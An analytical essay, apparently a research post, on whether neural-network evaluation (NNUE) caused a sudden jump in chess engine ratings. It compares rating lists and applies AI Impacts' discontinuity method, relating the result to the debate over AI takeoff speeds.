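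John Stanback wrote nearly all of Wasp's code alone. He dates its neural evaluation to version 5.00, released in November 2021 (*Wasp Chess Engine*). A CEGT tester measured a gain of 109 points after 1,600 games (*Wasp 5.00 released*, 2021). This estimate is more precise than SSDF's 89 points, which is based on 220 games for the old version and 280 for the new one.

Rebel had the largest gain. Schröder's earlier engine, ProDeo, had improved by only 200 to 250 points between 2003 and 2021, according to the release page for Rebel 14, which came out in January 2022. For the new engine he abandoned ProDeo's code and started from Fruit, an open-source engine from 2004. Another programmer's improvements to Fruit's search brought it to about ProDeo's level, and replacing its hand-crafted evaluation with a network then added 300 to 350 points. The change of program should therefore not account for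 much of the gain. But all these figures are approximate and come from the developer.

Chiron's 154-point gain is the weakest evidence for a jump. SSDF first listed version 3.01 in August 2016, and *Chiron 5 Released* (2021) dates from June 2021, so the gain averages little more than 30 points a year. SSDF's account of the new version doesn't mention a network. The gain does look sound, since Chiron 5.01 beat 3.01 by 28.5 to 11.5 head to head, which corresponds to a 158-point lead.

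### Measuring against an engine that stood still

Ethereal switched to neural network evaluation in stages, which makes a simple before-and-after comparison difficult. By November 2020 it used small networks for king-and-pawn endgames. In June 2021, version 13 came out in two forms: a free one with small improvements and a commercial one with full NNUE evaluation (Grant, *Commercial Release of Ethereal 13.00 (NNUE) for AVX2 Systems*).

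An unchanged engine can serve as a fixed reference point instead. Xiphos 0.6, which predates NNUE in chess, appears both on the SCCT (2021) list, based on games played at 10 minutes plus 2 seconds a move, and on the fast list that CCRL computed in May 2026. The table gives each engine's lead over Xiphos. All the CCRL ratings are for eight threads.

| Engine | Lead over Xiphos, SCCT 2021 | Lead over Xiphos, CCRL 2026 | Change |
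|---|---|---|---|
| Arasan 22.2, later 25.1 | −133 | 225 | +358 |
| rofChade 2.3, later 3.1 | −3 | 226 | +229 |
| Wasp 4.50, later 7.00 | −106 | 112 | +218 |
| Komodo 14.1, later Dragon 3.3 | 143 | 295 | +152 |
| Ethereal 12.75, later 14.25 | 116 | 262 | +146 |
| Stockfish 13, later 17.1 | 276 | 324 | +48 |
| Fire 8, unchanged | 133 | 83 | −50 |

Fire 8 is a useful check because, like Xiphos, it didn't change. Its lead over Xiphos should have stayed the same, so the 50-point fall comes from chance and differences between the lists. Most of the other engines gained much more than that. Their gains include several years of ordinary improvement as well as the effect of the network, and Stockfish's gain looks small partly because version 13 already had a network.

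### Poorer evaluations or fewer draws?

A weak hand-crafted evaluation leaves more for a network to correct. Weaker engines also draw fewer games, which widens rating gaps. Two direct matches help separate these explanations. *Arasan 23.0*, a post by Arasan's author Jon Dart (jdart, 2021), reported 400 games between the engine's first network version and its predecessor. The comparison is Kaufman's match between Stockfish 12 and Stockfish 11.

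| Match | Won | Drawn | Lost | Elo gain | Gain with draws left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arasan 23.0 and 22.3 | 238 | 135 | 27 | 204 | 378 |
| Stockfish 12 and 11 | 180 | 301 | 19 | 116 | 391 |

Arasan's ordinary Elo gain is 88 points larger, but without draws the two gains are almost equal. Draws made up 34% of Arasan's games and 60% of Stockfish's, and that difference alone could explain the gap. But the figures in the last column have errors of about 70 and 80 points because the new versions lost so few games. Dart also didn't give the time control. A moderate difference between the two networks' real benefits could therefore go undetected.

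Komodo doesn't easily fit the idea that poor evaluations explain the larger gains. When Kaufman announced Dragon, one forum member called the result strange, since people had long believed that Komodo had the better evaluation and Stockfish the better search. If so, Komodo should have gained less from a network than Stockfish. Another member replied, "Don't believe marketing." The argument is hard to settle without an independent measure of how good the old evaluations were.

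Wasp doesn't fit a simple rule that weaker engines gained more, either. SSDF rated Wasp's last version with a hand-crafted evaluation 70 points below Arasan's, yet the two engines gained almost the same amount on SSDF's list. Rebel, which started much lower, does fit the rule. Weaker engines tended to gain more, but an engine's old rating is a poor predictor of its exact gain.

An engine's opponents probably also affect how much it gains. Arasan 22.2 scored 49.7% on CCRL's 40/15 list, while Stockfish 11 scored 73%, so Arasan had more room to improve. That may be one reason it gained 128 points there and Stockfish only about 40.

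Later adopters also started with better networks. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Arasan's first network used a design compatible with Stockfish 13's, and Stockfish 13 was at least 35 points stronger than Stockfish 12. Part of Arasan's apparently larger gain therefore came from adopting the method a year later, after others had improved it.

### How independent are the gains?

These engines search differently, so their gains show that NNUE's benefit wasn't limited to Stockfish. The gains are much weaker evidence of several separate breakthroughs, because every programmer adopted the same invention and many also used the same tools, code or training data.

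Sharing between engines can be partial, as it was with Arasan. Dart trained its first network on positions from Arasan's own games. For the next major version, jdart reported in *Arasan 24.0 release* using the network structure of Stockfish 15 and a slightly modified copy of the Stockfish community's training program. The developers of Koivisto, another engine, used *Koivisto 5.0* to thank Grant for sharing scripts and Seer's author for offering training resources.

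Grant advertised Ethereal's networks as unusual because he had not derived them from Stockfish's networks or used those networks to train them. This suggests that many other strong networks did depend on Stockfish's. Komodo's developers also used their own network code, and trained on games and evaluations from Komodo.

The developers of Stockfish 14 said that free access to Leela's evaluations was "essential for the progress made". An improvement in Leela could therefore later raise Stockfish's rating, and then the rating of any engine whose author learned from Stockfish, so a rating list would show three gains from one improvement.

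However, a network that works well in one engine may not work well in another. In *Dragon by Komodo Chess* (2020), Kaufman described loading Dragon with a Stockfish network from around the release of Stockfish 12. It lost to Dragon's own network by 244 points over 2,200 very fast games, though Kaufman wasn't sure that the borrowed network worked properly in Dragon.

### Fat Fritz 2

The most public dispute about shared work began in February 2021, when the German company ChessBase released Fat Fritz 2 for €99.90 and advertised it as the new number one. Albert Silver, the journalist who had priced AlphaZero's hardware, trained its network. Open-source chess organizations replied in Lichess' *Fat Fritz 2 is a rip-off* that the engine was Stockfish with a different network and a few trivial changes. The network had the same structure as Stockfish's, with different layer sizes.

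The training also combined the two leading projects, Leela and Stockfish. The original Fat Fritz was a Leela network that ChessBase had sold with a renamed copy of the Leela engine. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Fat Fritz first scored the positions, and Stockfish's search then refined the learning.

ChessBase compared Fat Fritz 2 with an older Stockfish instead of the recent development version it was based on. The critics said that the newer Stockfish finished ahead of Fat Fritz 2 in independent tests, so the replacement network apparently added no strength. Treating Fat Fritz 2 as another engine that made a large gain would mean counting Stockfish's gain twice.

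Stockfish's licence allows people to sell modified copies, but they must provide the source code and pass on the same rights. Matthias Wüllenweber of ChessBase admitted that the first release had broken these terms and said the company had rushed to fix this within days. In comments on Lichess, he said he had told a central Leela developer about the plans for the first Fat Fritz and would not have published it if the project had objected.

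Two Stockfish developers sued ChessBase in 2021 and settled in November 2022. ChessBase conceded that both Fat Fritz 2 and Houdini 6 had violated Stockfish's licence, according to Lichess' *Settlement Reached in Stockfish v ChessBase*. It had maintained for years that Houdini was an original creation. Houdini 6.03 shared second place with Komodo 14.1 on SCCT's list, so the engines with hand-crafted evaluation had not been fully independent of Stockfish either.

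*The 20th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC20* raised the wider worry that engines might lose their identity if they differed only in their training data. It also raised the question of whether tournaments should offer separate prizes for engines without NNUE.

### The gap between first and tenth place

In June 2020 Leela led CEGT's new 25-minute list, 352 points ahead of Fritz 17 in tenth place. By 2026 the gaps between first and tenth place on CCRL's lists ranged from 40 to 63 points.

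| List | Date | First | Tenth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEGT, 25 min + 8 s | June 2020 | Leela, 3506 | Fritz 17, 3154 | 352 |
| SCCT, 10 min + 2 s | 2021 | Stockfish 13, 3604 | RubiChess 2.0.1, 3313 | 291 |
| CCRL fast list | May 2026 | Stockfish 17.1, 3792 | Caissa 1.22, 3752 | 40 |
| CCRL Fischer Random | September 2026 | Reckless 0.9.0, 4101 | Raphael 4.2.0, 4043 | 58 |
| CCRL Chess324 | September 2026 | Stockfish 18, 3829 | Alexandria 9.0 and Obsidian 16, 3766 | 63 |

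Schüle's CEGT list still had few engines, which may have made its gap too wide. SCCT's list is a better starting point because it included most of the leading engines for ordinary processors when few of Stockfish's rivals had full networks. Stockfish scored 83.8% on it.

More draws explain some of the narrowing, but probably not all of it. Fire 8's lead over Xiphos was 38% smaller on CCRL's list than on SCCT's, although neither engine had changed. If the gap at the top had shrunk by the same proportion, SCCT's 291 points would have become about 180, still far more than 40. The comparison is rough because draws are more common among the very best engines than between Fire and Xiphos.

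Reckless and PlentyChess were not in SCCT's top 20 in 2021, but both are now rated close to Stockfish. On CCRL's fast list, PlentyChess is 17 points behind and Reckless is 26 behind, though Reckless ran on one thread and the other two on eight. In Banks's September update, PlentyChess is also within 20 points of Stockfish 18 in both shuffled variants, and Reckless is about level with it.

The results behind the fast list show more of a difference than the ratings do:

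| Engine | Average opponent's rating relative to it | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 17.1 | −76 | 24.8% | 74.8% | 0.4% |
| PlentyChess 6.0.2 | −48 | 17.0% | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| Reckless 0.9.0 | −28 | 9.9% | 89.9% | 0.3% |
| Caissa 1.22 | −32 | 13.4% | 83.6% | 3.0% |

Only 40 points separate Caissa and Stockfish, but Caissa loses about seven times as large a share of its games. Reckless lost only about four of its 1,590 games, so it is as hard to beat as Stockfish. It wins much less often, partly because its opponents were closer to it in strength.

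Engines that never adopted a network have fallen far in the rankings. Houdini 6, joint second in 2021, was 86th on CCRL's fast list in May 2026, and Xiphos had dropped from eighth to 96th. The last Stockfish with a hand-crafted evaluation, from 31 July 2020, was 50th on Chessengeria's *Mac Chess Engines Rating List* in January 2024. Some of the engines above it were different versions of the same program, and others included newcomers such as Stormphrax and Viridithas.

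## Do the gains break the long-run trend?

The gains don't break the long-run trend by the usual test for a sudden jump in technology, which requires at least ten years of ordinary progress at once. Stockfish 12 was roughly zero to four years ahead of the earlier trend, depending on the rating list. The jump was very small on lists based on slower games, but in the fastest games Stockfish gained more between versions 11 and 12 than in the three years before.

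### Counting a jump in years

A gain of 100 points is two years' progress for engines that improve by 50 points a year, and ten years' progress for engines that improve by 10. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* therefore measures a jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it represents. AI Impacts is a research project that looks for sudden jumps in past technologies to help people judge how abruptly artificial intelligence might advance.

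Suppose a trend starts with rating R₀ at time t₀, the last rating before the possible jump is R₁ at t₁, and the new rating is R₂ at t₂. The past rate of progress is

r = (R₁ − R₀) / (t₁ − t₀)

and the size of the jump in years is

J = (R₂ − R₁) / r − (t₂ − t₁).

AI Impacts gives the example of a measure that has been rising by 2 units a year. It stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention takes it to 800. Those 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and five years have passed, so the invention puts the measure 95 years ahead of the trend.

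The rate depends only on the first and last points of the trend, not on a line fitted through all of them. The researchers choose the starting point by judgement and assume a straight line unless the data curve upwards. They wait for a second fast step before expecting faster progress. Because the formula subtracts the elapsed time, a long pause followed by catching up doesn't count as a jump.

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equals. It calls a jump substantial if it equals at least ten years, large if it equals at least a hundred, and "robust" if it clearly departs from an established trend. Across 37 technological trends, it found ten large robust jumps and five more of between ten and a hundred years.

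AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020) tracked the rating of the top program on SSDF's list at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. It found no jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The only jump that stood out came in 2008 and was equal to four years. The study was published in February 2020 and last updated that May, before Stockfish added its neural network. It also doesn't include AlphaZero, which SSDF never tested.

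### Rybka and the new computers of 2008

The 2008 jump shows how easily a change in testing can look like a change in chess programs. The top rating on the SSDF list rose from 2935 at the end of 2007 to 3238 a year later. Over the previous 23 years, the top rating had risen 1,304 points, or 57 a year. The 303-point rise equalled 5.3 years of progress at that rate, 4.3 more than the one year it took.

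A new program, Deep Rybka 3, had replaced Rybka 2.3.1 at the top at the same time as SSDF started to use a much faster computer. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, separated the two effects by comparing SSDF with the rating lists CCRL and CEGT, which had not changed their hardware. Their top ratings also jumped when Rybka 3 arrived, so the program must have caused part of SSDF's jump. SSDF's jump was roughly 120 points larger than theirs, which was also how much the average program on its list gained at the time.

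That gain is plausible for the new computer, which had four times as many cores, each twice as fast, and a 64-bit operating system instead of a 32-bit one. Grace estimated from CCRL's ratings of different Rybka versions that each doubling of the number of cores was worth 30 to 60 points and the 64-bit system about 30. That left at most 30 points for the faster cores.

That leaves about 180 points for Rybka. Dividing them by 57 gives a jump of only 2.2 years, but this is too low because the 57 points a year include gains from many earlier hardware upgrades. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress*, which summarizes Grace's work, reports that better algorithms had typically contributed 50–100% as much as better hardware. If that was true of chess, software supplied 19 to 28 points a year, and Rybka's jump was worth 5.5 to 8.7 years of software progress. That would make it the closest thing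 to a discontinuity in the SSDF record.

SSDF's best rating did not climb faster after the jump. It stayed between 3216 and 3238 until the end of 2012, then reached 3241 in 2013. Including the jump, the rating rose 306 points in six years, or 51 a year, which is close to the old average, so comparing only the start and end of the period would not reveal the jump.

Grace also found sudden rating changes that did not reflect changes in playing strength. In early 2012 all the top engines on CEGT's fast list lost around 200 points at once, although the programs were still available and could not have become weaker. The likely cause was a change of method. Banks thought some late jumps in CCRL's record came from its experiments with how it calculated ratings. Grace's curves for these lists came from archived copies made over several years, so changes in method could appear as changes in strength.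 Taking every version's rating from a single edition of a list avoids this problem.

### Stockfish 12 on the same test

Banks's list of November 2020 is such an edition. It shows four-thread ratings for 21 Stockfish releases, from version 1.4 to version 12, all calculated on the same day for the same reference hardware. Version 1.4 (July 2009) had 2947 points and version 11 (January 2020) had 3481, a gain of 534 points in ten and a half years, or 51 a year.

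Stockfish 12 appeared seven and a half months after version 11. At the trend rate, it would have gained 32 points in that time, and it gained 35 on the rating list. The extra 3 points equal less than a month of progress at that rate. Seven earlier releases had gained more than 35 points over their predecessors, though two of those gained only 36. The largest gains were 68 points for version 1.6.3 and 67 for version 1.7.1, which came out within a few months of each other.

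The table repeats the calculation for other sources. The ratings on the Computer Chess Index start with version 8.

| Source | Trend taken from | Points a year | Gain in 2020 | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCRL 40/15, 4 threads | versions 1.4 to 11 | 51 | 35 | 0.1 |
| CCRL 40/15, 1 thread | versions 1.4 to 11 | 55 | 42 | 0.1 |
| SSDF, May 2022 | versions 9 to 11 | 31 | 18 | 0.0 |
| SSDF, year-end leaders | 1984 to 2019 | 54 | 44 | −0.2 |
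| Computer Chess Index, 2 min 24 s + 1.12 s | versions 8 to 11 | 41 | 90 | 1.6 |
| Computer Chess Index, 60 s + 0.6 s | versions 8 to 11 | 32 | 105 | 2.6 |
| Computer Chess Index, 8 s + 0.08 s | versions 8 to 11 | 39 | 168 | 3.7 |
| CCRL fast list | borrowed | 41 | 110 | 2.1 |
| Developers' tests | estimated | 47 to 53 | 130 | about 2 |

The trend of 41 points a year for CCRL's fast list comes from the Index's longest games, which have almost the same time control. Stockfish also gained 41 points a year from version 8 to version 11 on CCRL's one-thread 40/15 list, so the figure is reasonable, but the result is only an estimate.

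When the Stockfish developers released version 14 in July 2021, they said it was at least 400 points ahead of version 7, a gain of about 80 points a year. Stockfish 12's jump in the developers' tests would equal only one year's progress at that rate. But the rate already includes the gain from the network, so this comparison would make the jump look less unusual than it was.

Subtracting 130 points for version 12 and the 35 that the Stockfish developers reported for version 13 leaves 235 points for the four years from version 7 to version 11 and the step from 13 to 14. That last step added 22 to 46 points on the Index, so the earlier progress was about 47 to 53 points a year. The jump at version 12 was equal to about two years of that progress.

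None of these numbers is exact. The error on CCRL's four-thread gain is 31 points, or 0.6 years, and the error on SSDF's 18-point gain is about a year and a half. Errors on the Index are harder to judge because version 11 is both the end of the trend and the start of the jump. If version 11's rating at 60 seconds is 20 points too low, the calculation understates the trend and overstates the jump, which would be 1.6 years instead of 2.6. If the rating is 20 points too high, the jump would be 4.2 years.

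The ten-year threshold is also very hard to reach on a list like CCRL's. At 51 points a year, Stockfish 12 would have needed to gain about 540 points. Version 11 scored 73% on four threads, and version 12 would have had to score over 98% against the same opponents. Those opponents can draw many slow games against almost any player, so even a perfect player might fall short. The slow-list result is therefore good evidence that ratings stayed on trend, but weaker evidence that nothing unusual had happened to the programs.

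### Choices that change the answer

A trend that starts in 2009 includes years when Stockfish was catching up with stronger programs. Starting later usually gives a slower rate and a larger jump. Each row below uses the trend between a different pair of versions and gives Stockfish 12's jump in years.

| Trend taken from | CCRL 40/15, 1 thread | CCRL 40/15, 4 threads | Index, 8 s | Index, 60 s | Index, 2 min 24 s |
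|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions 1.4 to 11 | 0.1 | 0.1 | – | – | – |
| Versions 8 to 11 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Versions 9 to 11 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Versions 10 to 11 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

The last row covers little more than a year, in which version 11 gained only 17 points on four threads and 29 in the Index's fastest games. A random error of 10 points would change those rates a lot, but no result in the table is close to ten years.

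The jump does pass the threshold if one records the best version available at the end of each year, as AI Impacts did for SSDF, instead of using release dates. At 60 seconds on the Index, Stockfish rose from 3279 points at the end of 2016 to 3322 at the end of 2019, or 14 points a year. At the end of 2020 it had 3488, which makes the jump 10.6 years.

This figure mostly reflects how the releases happened to fall within calendar years. Stockfish 11 came out on 18 January 2020, so yearly data counts its 61-point gain together with the gain from the network instead of as part of the trend. With actual release dates, the jump at this time control is 2.6 years. Yearly data can also hide a jump, as in SSDF's case. The top rating on its list rose by 44 points in 2020, but it rose by more in at least 14 earlier years. New hardware helped in most of those years, but in 2002, 2006, 2014 and 2018 the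 leader ran on the same kind of machine as the year before.

SSDF's trend of 54 points a year up to 2019 includes gains from decades of faster computers, whereas the 44 points gained in 2020 came on an unchanged machine. If software supplied only a third to a half of the trend, the jump becomes 0.6 to 1.4 years instead of slightly less than zero. CCRL's Stockfish series doesn't have this problem because it assumes the same hardware throughout.

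The trend is also slower when it follows the best engine of any kind instead of Stockfish alone. Grace reports that in 2013 the top engine on CCRL's slow list was 256 points ahead of Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006, on the same number of processors, or about 37 points a year. Against this rate, Stockfish 12's gain of 42 points on one thread is a jump of half a year.

The step is smaller if Leela is counted. Before Stockfish had a neural network, Leela on a strong graphics card was 45 points ahead of four-thread Stockfish 11 on CCRL's fast list. If Stockfish 12 gained 110 points on four threads too, it raised the top rating by only 65. Leela had already added the other 45, but only for people with a suitable graphics card.

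The remaining candidate is AlphaZero. Grace later read its rating as just below 3500 from a small chart by its creators, and warned that the chart's labels were unclear. SSDF's leader had 3366 points at the end of 2016, so adding AlphaZero to that list at 3500 in 2017 would give a jump of 1.5 years of progress. But the chart's ratings came from a different pool, so they aren't directly comparable with SSDF's.

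The margins over Stockfish 8 are a safer starting point. On CCRL's four-thread list, Stockfish had been gaining 59 points a year up to that version, which was 13 months old when DeepMind announced AlphaZero. A lead of 52 points is slightly less than the trend predicts for those 13 months, and a lead of 100 points is a jump of 0.6 years beyond the trend. DeepMind's slow games probably understate the lead AlphaZero would have had on a rating list, but a ten-year jump would require a lead of about 650 points.

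### A series joined in 2020

Many people will see this record in a chart based on Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024), which covers 1985 to 2023 and combines two sources. For the years up to 2019, the compilers read the ratings by hand from a Chess.com video, which had drawn mainly on SSDF. For 2020 onwards, they used archived copies of SSDF's own lists.

The join falls between the last year of Stockfish with hand-crafted evaluation and the first year with a network, where an error would most affect the comparison. SSDF recalculates old ratings as new games come in, so copies of its list from different dates disagree slightly. Stockfish 10 led with 3529 points at the end of 2019 but had 3514 in the May 2022 list. Stockfish 12 had 3573 in 2020 and 3555 in the May 2022 list. The gap between the two versions is 44 points if each rating comes from its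 own year and 41 if both come from the later list. Mixing the lists could give a gap of 26 or 59.

SSDF's leader in 2022 and 2023 was Leela on a graphics card, so the end of the series reflects a change in the type of computer as well as the program. The chart's title is also broader than its data, which are the highest ratings among the engines SSDF tested, at SSDF's pace and on its machines. The chart is adequate for showing four decades of steady improvement, but not for settling a dispute over 20 or 30 points in 2020.

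### Growth after Stockfish 12

People who argue about whether AI will progress suddenly have used chess as an example. Paul Christiano expects AI to advance fairly gradually, while Eliezer Yudkowsky expects sudden advances. In a September 2021 conversation that they published with Ajeya Cotra, Christiano asked Yudkowsky whether neural evaluation would show as a noticeable jump in a graph of engine quality. Yudkowsky guessed that the line would steepen for Deep Blue, level off, then jump for the "Alpha series", but he had no strong opinion and couldn't recall anyone being surprised by the chess trend.

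Christiano pointed to the SSDF list the next day. He thought its last entry was the first version with neural evaluation, and said he wouldn't know the impact until there was another entry from after the networks had been refined.

The Index now includes those later entries. The table shows how many years ahead Stockfish is of a straight-line continuation of its progress from version 8 to version 11.

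| Version | Released | 8 s + 0.08 s | 60 s + 0.6 s | 2 min 24 s + 1.12 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | September 2020 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 14.1 | October 2021 | 5.6 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| 18 | January 2026 | 4.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Christiano was right that the first version didn't show the whole effect. Better networks increased the lead by 45% to 65% within 14 months, although the search also improved in that time. Even in the fastest games, the combined jump was 5.6 years, well below ten.

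Stockfish's rating then rose more slowly. From version 14.1 to version 18, it gained 25 points a year in the fastest games and 11 to 14 at the two slower time controls. By January 2026, its rating at the longest time control was half a year behind where its old rate of progress would have taken it without any jump.

Taking the whole period from version 12 to version 18 gives a simple comparison with the years before the network:

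| Time control | Points a year, versions 8 to 11 | Points a year, versions 12 to 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 s + 0.08 s | 39 | 42 |
| 60 s + 0.6 s | 32 | 26 |
| 2 min 24 s + 1.12 s | 41 | 25 |

The network therefore seems to have produced a one-time rise in ratings, spread over almost two years, after which they grew at the old rate or more slowly.

Gains on CCRL's slow list fell earlier. On Banks's list of May 2022, Stockfish gained 41 points a year on one thread between versions 8 and 11, and 34 between versions 12 and 15. On four threads, the rate fell from 31 to 18. By version 15, both series were within about two months of the old trend, so the arrival of the network is barely visible in either.

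Stockfish gained only 3 points on four threads between versions 13 and 15. Kaufman expected it to need about forty years to climb from 3540 to 3600, and thought even this was probably too optimistic because of diminishing returns. The two versions were released 14 months apart, so the climb would take about 23 years at that rate, which still supports his point that progress was slow. Stockfish has since reached about 3650 on CCRL's 40/15 list, though the 2024 recalculation accounts for part of that rise.

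The developers' own figures show less of a slowdown. They reported gains of up to 50 points for Stockfish 16, up to 46 each for Stockfish 17 and 18, and up to 44 for Stockfish 19. Those gains total at most 186 points over about four and a half years, or at most 42 a year, compared with the estimated 47 to 53 a year before Stockfish adopted its neural network. On Pohl's list in November 2026, the best development build was already 9 points above Stockfish 19.

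### Why the line may have to bend

The rise in ratings could slow even if programmers still have new ideas, because chess ratings have an upper limit. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) explains why. If an engine plays half its games without a mistake against an opponent that always plays the best possible move, it averages at least half a point in those games, because both sides play equally well. Even if it loses all the others, it scores 25% overall, which puts its rating at most about 191 points below the perfect player's.

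The post cites an estimate that the limit is around 3600, from research by Ken Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess ratings. At the time, Stockfish was rated about 3400 and AlphaZero perhaps 3500. Several lists now have ratings above 3600, but each list has its own baseline, so this doesn't prove the estimate wrong. The useful part of the argument is that an engine has less room to improve as more of its games are free of errors.

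AI Impacts assumes that chess ratings rise in a straight line, but on CCRL's four-thread list Stockfish's progress had already slowed, from 59 points a year up to version 8 to 32 points a year between versions 8 and 11. Someone who noticed this in early 2020 would have predicted a gain of about 20 points over the next seven and a half months, instead of the 32 predicted by the straight line. The actual gain of 35 points was almost six months ahead of the slower trend, but less than a month ahead of the straight line.

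For fast games, the evidence from 2020 doesn't support the possibility that progress would have slowed further without NNUE, and that the network kept it on the old trend line. Pohl had measured a gain of 33 points from classical development in the six months before the network arrived, so hand-crafted Stockfish was still improving quickly.

### One step or one more good idea?

The evidence for a sudden jump is strongest in fast games. In the Index's 8-second games, Stockfish gained 126 points in the 38 months from version 8 to version 11, then 168 in less than eight months. In the 60-second games, the two gains were almost equal, at 104 and 105 points. The Chess Programming Wiki's graph of the developers' tests from 2020 rises sharply after the merge. In these tests, versions of one engine played each other under constant conditions, so neither new hardware nor a change in rating calculations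 caused the rise.

People who see continuity can accept all of this and argue that the earlier trend was made of steps too. Rybka's rating rose sharply in 2006 and again in 2008. Stockfish gained 135 points on CCRL's four-thread list in about half a year around the start of 2010, nearly four times the gain from Stockfish 12 on the same list. A participant in the forum thread *SF Progression since Fishtest inception* thought that probably only Rybka's rise from version 1 to version 3 had matched Stockfish's pace since Fishtest. Komodo and Houdini had nearly kept up, which the participant credited to the spread of proper testing methods.

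If good ideas arrive every few years, their average effect is already part of the trend, and NNUE is one more of them. This explains why the slow lists look so regular over a decade. It explains the fast games less well, because there the network brought several years of average progress at once. The sources also cover different years. The Index's trend starts with version 8, so it leaves out the large early gains. Including them would make the trend steeper and the Index's jumps look smaller. A comment on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* put Stockfish's gain at about 700 points in eight years on constant hardware, though it described this as a high figure. At that rate, even the 168 points would equal only about 1.9 years of progress.

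Scott Alexander's summary of the wider debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, lists chess engines among Christiano's examples of gradual progress and the Go program AlphaGo among Yudkowsky's examples of sudden progress. Listing chess as gradual is fair for the long-run record, but Christiano had been less definite about the effect of neural networks.

Go had a larger jump, by Christiano's rough calculation. He put DeepMind's best program about 3,200 points above the best of 2012, and Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year. That is 16 years of progress in about five, so the program was 11 years ahead of the trend. He subtracted at least two years for more powerful hardware and some more because self-play exaggerates ratings, but still settled on about ten. He thought Go programs could improve so quickly because people had previously invested very little in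 them. Chess programmers had been competing for decades, so a newcomer had less room to improve on existing programs.

Yudkowsky worried that with hindsight one can always find a measure that makes progress look smooth, and asked what the chess graph would look like if it used pawn handicaps instead of ratings. No pawn-handicap series exists for the engines of 2020, but progress can also be measured in doublings of computing speed. By Hippke's measurements, the improvement from Stockfish 3 to Stockfish 13 took just under eight years and equalled the effect of doubling Stockfish 3's computing speed five times. Kaufman guessed that version 12 alone contributed 1.6 to 2 doublings. Version 13 probably added about half a doubling.

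This leaves 2.5 to 2.9 doublings for the nearly seven years from version 3 to version 11, or about 0.4 a year. On that measure, Stockfish 12's jump equaled three to five years of progress. If version 12 was worth only one doubling, as Komodo's results with extra time suggest, the jump equaled a little over one year. The estimate depends heavily on Kaufman's guess, but even when measured in computing speed instead of rating points, the jump isn't close to ten years.
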